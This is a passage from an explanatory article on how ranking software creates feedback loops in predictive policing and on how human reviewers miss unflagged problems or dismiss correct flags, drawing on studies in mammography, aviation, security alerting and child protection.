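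The loop runs faster when the rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated the loop using data on drug crime in Oakland, California, assembled by Lum and Isaac for an earlier study. The district with the most police records had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the district with the second most had 2.82. In proportion to drug use, the first district should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the simulation its share converged on 100 per cent. After every round, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing, which kept the urn small enough for new finds to change its mix within the 1,000 simulated days. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without this feature, although the drift should then be slower.

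The Oakland records were skewed even before the simulation began. Police had logged 609 incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another that researchers picked at random, although estimated drug use in the two differed only by a factor of about 1.6.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the forecasting formula of PredPol, a commercial patrol system, on the same data. The formula treats crimes like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share.

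### Reports from residents

Police also learn of crimes when residents call them. These calls come from both districts, wherever the officer went that day, so balls for the neglected district are still added to the urn and its share can no longer fall to zero. But the crimes officers find themselves still favour the district they visit more, so the neglected district's share settles somewhere between the correct value and zero.

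If finds and reports have equal weight, and both follow the true crime rates λ, district A's share settles at the value of *x* that satisfies

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A(1+x)}{\lambda_A(1+x)+\lambda_B(2-x)}$$

The table applies this formula, which follows from the more general one that Ensign and colleagues derive, to their examples.

| Busier district's share of patrols | Correct | Finds only | Finds and reports |
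|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, two districts with the most records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, busiest district and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

In these examples, reports from residents reduce the error to a few percentage points, though, as Ensign and colleagues stress, they do not remove it. A police force that gets half its data from residents should therefore have a much smaller error than one that relies on what its own officers find.

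Crime reports can stop a runaway feedback loop, but they can still leave a steady bias if people report crime at different rates in different places. Akpinar and colleagues let reporting rates vary by district in a simulation based on Bogotá. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, whatever the true level of crime there.

Organisations in other fields differ in how much they learn from outside about the cases they missed. A bank's customers usually notice when money disappears and call the bank. A patient whose haemorrhage the software missed may come back with worse symptoms. A company may hear nothing about an intruder who quietly copies its files, so a security team that trains its system only on the alerts it opened is closer to the "finds only" column.

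### Repairing the loop

Ensign and colleagues' fix is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A and 10 per cent to district B, the force discards 90 per cent of the crimes officers find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new one only if the two colours differ.

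With *x* again as A's share, the chance of adding an A ball on a given day is now *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x*. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears in both, so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, however uneven the patrols are. In the Oakland simulations, the repaired urn settled at the correct split. PredPol's forecasts also fluctuated around the correct value, though with a lot of noise. The force can filter the incoming data without changing the software. It should not filter residents' reports, since they do not depend on where the officer went.

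When patrols are split 90/10 between two districts with equal crime rates, the repair discards 82 per cent of the force's finds. The force could instead keep them all and give less weight to finds from the more heavily patrolled district, which has the same effect on average.

A more serious limit is that both versions need every district to get some patrols. The urn guarantees this because a random draw decides where the officer goes. A force that always sends officers to the highest-scoring areas has no finds from the other areas, and a security team that always reads the top 100 alerts has none from the alerts below them. Discarding or reweighting data cannot make up for outcomes that nobody collected. Ensign and colleagues add that the repair may fail if officers' finds or residents' reports do not follow the true crime rates.

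Greater review capacity also weakens the feedback loop. Weerts and colleagues simulated 3,340 payments a day, with the same 10 per cent fraud rate for men and women. The initial training data made one sex look more fraudulent, and the model retrained every day on the transactions analysts had checked. When analysts could check only 1 per cent of transactions, the inequality between men and women grew over the 25 days. When they could check 10 per cent, they saw a wider variety of cases, which partly corrected the records. The simulation leaves out reports from customers, so it probably exaggerates the problem for a real bank.

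### When biased selection does not produce a biased model

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased selections can reverse that bias rather than copy it. Whether it does depends on which outcome the model learns to predict and how the organisation treats the people nobody checked.

Suppose the earlier example of 100 pedestrians, of whom 12 carry contraband, also includes a second group of 100. The two groups are exactly alike except for race, but officers are so biased against the second group that they search everyone in it.

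| What the model learns to predict | Group searched on suspicion | Group searched without exception |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Whether officers search the person | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Contraband found, with unsearched people counted as clean | 8 of 100 (8%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| True rate of contraband | 12% | 12% |

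When biased officers search one group more than another, a model trained on the outcomes of those searches rates the over-searched group as less risky. Officers searched that group indiscriminately, so its results reflect the whole group, while the other group's results come only from people who looked suspicious. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, because the more biased the officers are against a group, the more the model favours it. Models that predict the officers' decisions, or that treat unsearched people as if a search had found nothing, inherit the officers' bias instead.

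The same reversal can occur when bias leads to fewer records instead of more. If a manager hires people from one group only when they are exceptional, those few employees perform very well. A model trained on employees' performance then overrates other applicants from that group.

A reversal requires all three of these conditions: the organisation knows outcomes only for selected people, the selectors apply a different threshold to one group, and they use information that is missing from the data. If officers relied only on recorded details, the search results would show the true rate for both groups, and there would be no reversal. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers record results honestly and don't, for example, plant evidence. If the model may not use race, and the other data do not reveal it, the effect can be in either direction.

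The researchers tested the idea on records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information, then removed some of the searches to imitate police forces with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias rose, the model trained on search outcomes placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, and the other two kinds of model placed more of them there. This matches the theory on realistic data, but because the researchers created the bias, it does not show how a model trained on the force's actual decisions would behave.

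The urn is one of the models that count unchecked people as clean. No ball goes in when the officer skips a district, just as when the officer visits and finds nothing. If the force recorded finds per visit instead, the data would reveal the rates of 10 and 11 per cent, as long as both districts kept getting visits. The same problem arises when a security team labels its unread alerts "benign" before retraining. Leaving those alerts out of the training data would remove one source of bias.

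Leaving untested patients out of the training data does not fully solve the problem. Chang and Wiens show that training only on tested patients is sound if doctors choose whom to test based on recorded characteristics. But they note that doctors often follow a sharp rule, such as whether the patient has a certain symptom. Some kinds of patient then hardly appear in the training data, so the model's predictions for them have to be extrapolated from other patients.

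### Evidence from real patrols

Field trials of predictive policing have mainly measured whether crime fell, with mixed results. For instance, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* reports that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Such trials provide little evidence about whether the software's estimates of crime became less accurate.

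The closest thing to a field test of bias is a trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet. Either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human crime analyst had chosen the boxes. The maps were assigned at random, and the officers did not know which kind they had received.

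*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the target boxes for police patrols with arrests on days when analysts chose them. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes. In the Foothill division they were lower, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

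This is good evidence that switching from analysts' maps to the algorithm's did not change the racial mix of arrests. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops, mainly because the algorithm did not use arrests as data. It used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, most of which victims report themselves, so in the urn model's terms it ran almost entirely on residents' reports. Patrol software in general does not rely on arrests alone, as *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes, so the Oakland simulation of drug arrests describes an unfavourable case rather than a typical one.

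The doubling of arrests inside the boxes fits one step of the urn model, in which police find more crime where the software sends them. If the department had fed those arrests back into the software, they would have seemed to confirm its forecasts. The normal rate of arrests per crime is not evidence against such feedback, because the urn model produces runaway feedback even though its officer finds crime at exactly the true rate. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests, or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

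The design would also have made a slow drift hard to see. The trial lasted five to eight months in each division, and because the maps alternated by day, both methods drew on the same growing record of crime. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol and served as its directors. This is a reason to want an independent replication, although random assignment limits how much their interest could have influenced the result.

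Analysts' maps may also create feedback loops, which complicates the comparison with analysts. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. They tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Patrols became more concentrated over time under both methods. If that also happens in practice, a trial comparing the two methods could find no difference even though both make patrols more concentrated.

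In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and it was usually the fairer method over the 300 days. But its bias grew faster than that of hot-spot maps based on a full year of data, so it might have become the less fair method in a longer simulation. In some settings the extra patrols went to mostly white neighbourhoods, whereas in Oakland they went to mostly Black ones. The direction of a feedback loop seems to depend on the local records it starts from, so a police force can't assume that its own software will repeat the Oakland result. The Baltimore simulation also treats recorded crime as all crime, so it can't show how well either method matched patrols to crimes the police never heard about.

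## Why do people miss what was not flagged and dismiss what was?

People also make mistakes about cases they do open. They overlook more problems in cases the software hasn't flagged, and they dismiss some correct flags. Both habits are partly sensible, because most unflagged cases are harmless and, in many systems, so are most flagged ones. This makes the habits hard to train away, and a person who opens a case won't necessarily correct the software's error.

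### Experiments with pilots and students

Research on automation bias started in aviation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the pilots followed this advice although their instruments contradicted it, while 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

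Skitka later compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and report when they passed certain points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

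Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events.

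On these averages, the aid raised the share of correct responses from about 82 to 94 per cent when it worked and lowered it from about 99 to 47 per cent when it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on roughly one event in five, although people would probably start to use it differently before then.

### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people save effort. Searching through the evidence is tiring, and relying on a flag, or the absence of one, is quicker. Skitka's students fit this explanation quite well, because they checked the gauges too rarely even though they did not trust the aid too much. They thought it announced only about 81 per cent of events, when it correctly announced 94 per cent.

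Other researchers put more weight on the trust people develop in a system that is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a very reliable system's errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

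Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish weak automation bias, where people never consult the evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, where they see that evidence and follow the system anyway. Giving staff more time to look could help them correct a ranking system when the bias is of the weak kind, but would do little about the strong kind.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not overcome it. But Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on a scan, so it doesn't require a heavy workload.

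Finally, a flag draws the eye. A person who looks longer at a marked spot has less time for the rest of the image, even if they don't trust the software too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly because it hides this variety of causes. Organisations that blame over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

### Why people miss rare targets

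People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made the effect widely known. Volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

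Some of these misses happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. Letting them correct these mistakes reduces the effect but does not eliminate it, and the effect also persists when the experimenter makes them slow down. Two other causes have better support. People stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they never looked directly at most of the targets they missed. They also require stronger evidence before they report a target, although their ability to tell targets from other objects stays about the same.

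A ranking system creates this rarity at the bottom of the list. If a share *p* of all cases has the problem, and the software flags a share *s* of those cases and a share *f* of the others, the share of unflagged cases with the problem is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

In the main example from the FDA's queue model, 10 per cent of scans show the disease, and the software flags 95 per cent of those and 12 per cent of the rest. A radiologist who reads the flagged scans first therefore goes from a group in which 47 per cent of scans show the disease to one in which 0.6 per cent do, or about 1 in 160. More sensitive software would make the disease even rarer among the unflagged scans.

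Radiologists are rational to demand more evidence of disease on unflagged scans. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is 20 times as common on diseased scans as on healthy ones, and that the shadow and the software's flag are independent evidence. On an unsorted list, the patient has a 69 per cent chance of having the disease. The chance is 95 per cent if the scan was flagged, and only 11 per cent if it was not. A radiologist who ignores the shadow on unflagged scans will therefore be right about eight times out of nine. But if the disease is a brain haemorrhage, missing it in one patient does far more harm than giving the other eight an unnecessary second look.

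Evidence for this effect in hospitals is mixed. Over six months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with known cancers to the normal work of a screening service, and the readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Gur and colleagues, however, found that prevalence made very little difference when radiologists read chest images. The effect may also depend on motivation, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who care about the task are less prone to it. Early quitting could explain some of the drop to 12 seconds per "normal" X-ray in Singapore.

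Kunar and colleagues studied flags and rare targets together. They trained 24 volunteers, who were not radiologists, to recognise one kind of cancer, then had each search 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained it. A red box imitated a software prompt. It surrounded 60 of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place on 20 images with cancer, and was missing from the other 20. It also appeared on about a quarter of the healthy images. As a result, 6.4 per cent of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5 per cent of those without one.

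The volunteers missed about 25 per cent of the cancers on images with no box. Other volunteers, who searched without any boxes in an earlier experiment, missed significantly fewer, so the aid seems to have made people more likely to miss these cancers. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier volunteers searched only 1,000 images at low prevalence. When the researchers later asked people to look for a range of masses, wrong prompts still increased misses, but rarity no longer made a difference. Rarity and missing flags can both cause misses, but their effects are not simply additive.

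### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI system, which outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100.

The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. Of the 60 cases, 14 were cancers it had missed and 14 were healthy cases in which it had flagged something. The rest were 26 cancers it had found and 6 healthy cases it had correctly left unmarked.

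For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

Readers raised fewer false alarms with AI, even on healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. On the 14 such cases, specificity, meaning the share that readers correctly judged to be healthy, rose from 21 per cent to 39 per cent. In one of these cases, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had flagged three regions in that case, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. The system displayed every region that scored 10 or more, so readers may have taken a low-scoring flag as reassurance.

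Both changes mean that the readers raised fewer suspicions in the second round. Since every reader used the AI in that round, some of the change may have come from familiarity with the test rather than the AI. But the eye movements suggest that the AI did matter. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change between rounds would probably have shown up in the other cases too.

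The way people looked at the missed cancers changed only slightly. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. This alone seems unlikely to have cut sensitivity by 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing because the AI had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues present their results as a guide for future studies rather than a measure of everyday practice. The test used one company's software, and the readers had little experience with AI. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in normal screening. If the low-prevalence effect applies, misses could be more common in practice than in the test. But most hospitals would not accept an AI system that misses 14 of 40 cancers, so far fewer women would be exposed to this kind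 of error in practice.

### An older study of the same effect

Two decades earlier, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reported a similar pattern with much cruder software. Twenty British screening readers were asked to decide which of 60 women to recall for further tests, using images on which the software had placed prompts. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, placing either no prompt or prompts only in the wrong area. The readers did so badly that the researchers recruited another 19 to read the same cases without prompts.

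| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no prompt | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with prompts | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases without prompts | 94% | 88% |

Readers with prompts recalled fewer women in every row of the table. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the readers with prompts may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap was 25 percentage points for cancers without a prompt and 9 points for cancers with a correct one. Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded six that experienced readers considered undetectable, the gap for cancers without a prompt was still 21 points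 (33 per cent compared with 54).

Researchers have proposed two ways a missing prompt could cause readers to miss an abnormality. Readers may stop searching too early, or they may notice something odd but dismiss it because there was no prompt. The second kind of miss would mean that readers also used the software to judge abnormalities, when it was meant only to help them notice them.

Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the absence of a prompt can be sensible. The software placed about two prompts on the average case, so an image with none was unusual and probably healthy. In the test, however, the software missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in an earlier trial with the same readers. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four of the ten thought the proportion of missed cancers had not changed, and five found the prompts more useful than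 before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

### Better results overall

A Dutch eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, shows the benefit of the same change in attention. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case (the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 per cent, although both differences could be due to chance.

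With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1 per cent, and spent 5.4 seconds on the area with the cancer instead of 4.4. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured them and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them look again. This helps when the score is right, but the same reassurance can do harm when the AI gives a cancer a low score.

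The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The Dutch averages cover all cancers, while Taib and colleagues singled out the ones that the AI missed. Suppose an AI system misses one cancer in ten, and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those. This lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If the AI also makes readers 4 points more likely to find the other nine in ten, they will find more cancers overall.

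Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* compares Taib and colleagues' result with another study from July 2026, in which AI raised general radiologists' detection of cancer towards the level of breast specialists. A screening service needs this kind of average to decide whether to use the software, but the average doesn't measure how well readers catch the software's mistakes. Readers could become worse at this while their overall results improve.

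### False alarms and the flags people dismiss

False alarms lead people to dismiss items that were flagged. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. It comes partly from exhaustion at the number of alerts and partly from reasonably learning that alerts often need no action.

A single prompt can be weak evidence of cancer. The software that Alberdi and colleagues studied placed an average of 2.06 prompts per case, and about 0.86 per cent of women screened in the UK have breast cancer. Readers screening 1,000 women would therefore see about 2,060 prompts and fewer than nine cancers. Even if the software marked every cancer in both views of the breast, fewer than 1 per cent of its prompts would be correct.

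Readers who see so many wrong prompts have good reason to dismiss most of them, but they may dismiss correct ones too. In the 2004 experiment, readers chose not to recall the woman in 19 per cent of decisions on correctly prompted cancers. In an earlier trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the prompts had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity, although the software had found around 90 per cent of cancers in previous tests. A plausible reason is that readers could not tell the few useful prompts from the rest.

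The incentive is stronger in security operations centres. In the centre with up to 134,000 alerts a day, 0.01 per cent of alerts were true attacks, so an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Feedback strengthens the incentive, because a false alarm takes up the analyst's time at once, while a wrongly dismissed attack may not be discovered for months, if ever.

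Some evidence suggests that early experience with a system has a lasting effect. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI tool. Those who met misleading recommendations early kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved, while others who saw it succeed early came to accept its advice with little scrutiny. Participants also accepted confidently worded advice more readily than cautiously worded advice.

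This is weak evidence, because Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part, and some participants were not security analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, the tool did the same things early on for both groups, and the groups differed only in what they noticed or how they reacted to it. The sceptical participants may have been more sceptical from the start.

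People may also be more willing to reject a machine's opinion than a colleague's. In many breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test in which AI replaced the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Second readers also dismissed a small number of correct AI flags. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent with a human first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not correct enough of them.

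Military history has fatal examples of both failures. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the crews had seen that the system was unreliable. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. It is unclear whether earlier false alarms contributed to that decision.

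An organisation setting a threshold for flags has to trade missed cases against false flags. Taib and colleagues advise software companies to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false flags, but without adding more flags overall. With a given algorithm, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to find more cancers also adds flags. Extra flags also take time. In their study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no flags to 34 seconds with four or more. Each reader saw only 60 cases with AI, so the study could not show how readers would treat flags after months of false alarms.

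### What an override rate can and cannot tell

Managers often look at how often staff override a system to judge whether they still think for themselves. But the override rate mixes two very different numbers. If a share *w* of flags is wrong, and staff dismiss a share *c* of the wrong flags and a share *d* of the right ones, then

$$\text{override rate} = w\,c + (1-w)\,d$$

A careful person has a high *c* and a low *d*. In an invented example, two analysts each receive 1,000 flags, of which 900 are wrong, and each dismisses 900 flags.

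| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags dismissed (of 900) | 890 | 810 |
| Right flags dismissed (of 100) | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were corrective | 99% | 90% |
| Real problems caught (of 100) | 90 | 10 |

Analyst A reads the flags carefully and Analyst B might as well dismiss nine out of ten at random, yet both have the same override rate. The share of corrective overrides is also a poor measure of their judgement. B's overrides were right 90 per cent of the time simply because 90 per cent of the flags were wrong. The two analysts differ in how many of the correct flags they dismissed.

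A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff may agree with the system because it is right or because they have stopped checking.

An organisation has a record of every dismissed flag, so it can settle the question by checking a sample of them. But when someone overlooks a problem that the software did not flag, there is no override to check. The organisation therefore cannot use override data to find errors like those Taib's readers made on the cancers the AI missed.

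### Expertise, time pressure and the task

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by asking people for an opinion before and after they see the software's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate to consult. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In about 7 per cent of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that agreed with it.

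This figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of cases, experts would have followed it into error in at least 28 per cent of the cases where that could happen. But some of these reversals might have occurred without the AI, since experts often judge the same image differently the second time. Overall, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI.

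Half of the estimates had a time limit. Time pressure did not make the experts switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the correct answer. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight. Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people in a hurry rely on automation less. One possible reason is that a hurried person can save time either by accepting advice or by not reading it, depending on how the task is set up.

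Bias also tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific decision than when it only supports the person's analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

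Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience reduced the effect a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of scans for bulges in the brain's arteries. Of the cases where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so it does not prove that experts are immune to automation bias. Rosbach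 and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

Training may help outside medicine too. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. West Point teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The difference could come from the training, the kind of person who attends or who chose to respond.

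Most of this evidence for expertise concerns wrong advice, which an expert can compare with the image. Expertise seems to offer less protection when there is no flag. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the AI did not mark them. In an early study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. No experiment described here compares how much experience helps against wrong flags and against missing ones, so the difference could also come from the tasks. But an organisation can't assume that senior staff who are good at rejecting false flags will be as good at catching its system's false negatives.

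## Can people tell when the ranking is wrong?

To correct a wrong score, a person has to come across the case and then recognise that the score is wrong. For false negatives, the share that overrides can correct is therefore

$$\text{share corrected} = v \times c$$

where *v* is the share of false negatives that someone looks at, and *c* is the share of those that the person recognises. The security team in the invented example recognises every real alert it opens, so its *c* is 1. But it opens none of the 11 real alerts outside the top 100, so *v* is 0 and its overrides correct none of them. The breast screening readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had the opposite problem. They looked at every mammogram, but found only 39 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed.

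### What an override can reach

A reviewer who disagrees with a high score can dismiss the case or move it down the list, because the system has already shown them the case. Whether anyone can disagree with a low score depends on how the organisation uses the scores.

| Use of the scores | Score wrongly high | Score wrongly low |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off that removes low-scoring cases | Reviewer can dismiss the case | Nobody sees the case unless someone outside the queue reports it |
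| Worklist that staff do not finish | Reviewer can dismiss the case | The same, for every case left at the end |
| Worklist that staff finish | Reviewer can dismiss the case | Reviewer can still find the problem, but late |
| Score shown beside a case that staff consider anyway | Reviewer can disregard the score | Reviewer can disregard the score |

Being good at dismissing cases does not make up for the gaps in the right-hand column. When staff reject flags, they correct only the scores that were too high. A manager who sees them do this every day might wrongly think they are keeping the system in check.

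People who don't work from the queue can sometimes get a case reviewed that staff would not have reached. For example, a doctor who is worried about a patient can phone the radiologist and ask for the scan to be read now, whatever its score. This only works if someone has already noticed the problem in another way.

Child-abuse hotlines belong in the last row of the table. Staff consider every call, so *v* is 1, and a wrong score stays uncorrected only when staff don't recognise that it is wrong. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that Allegheny County's screening tool uses only information that staff can look up themselves, although they may not have time to read it all. Staff also have the caller's account, which the tool lacks. These conditions favour human override, so a good result at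 a hotline would be weak evidence that override works for a team that never opens its low-scoring cases.

### A fault in the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016 and later discovered that some of the scores shown to staff had been wrong. The main cause was that the database queries supplying the tool with data sometimes returned a zero when the family's records contained something else. The records were correct, and staff could open them.

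De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recomputed the score each family should have had and compared it with the one staff saw. Their data cover 11,802 referrals on which staff were free to decide. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how staff responded to errors.

Among referrals displayed with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Staff also investigated about 30 per cent of the referrals displayed with the lowest scores, but very few of those whose recomputed score was that low.

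The same pattern appears among families that should have carried the "mandatory" flag. Staff investigated these families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of foster care was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They treated these referrals much like correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals displayed with the mandatory flag, but 57 per cent of those where the flag was an error. This suggests that they recognised some of the wrong flags, even though rejecting one required a supervisor's approval.

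That last comparison is based on very few families. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) count only 41 wrongly flagged referrals in a slightly different sample. Of 41 referrals, the difference between 57 and 66 per cent is about four families.

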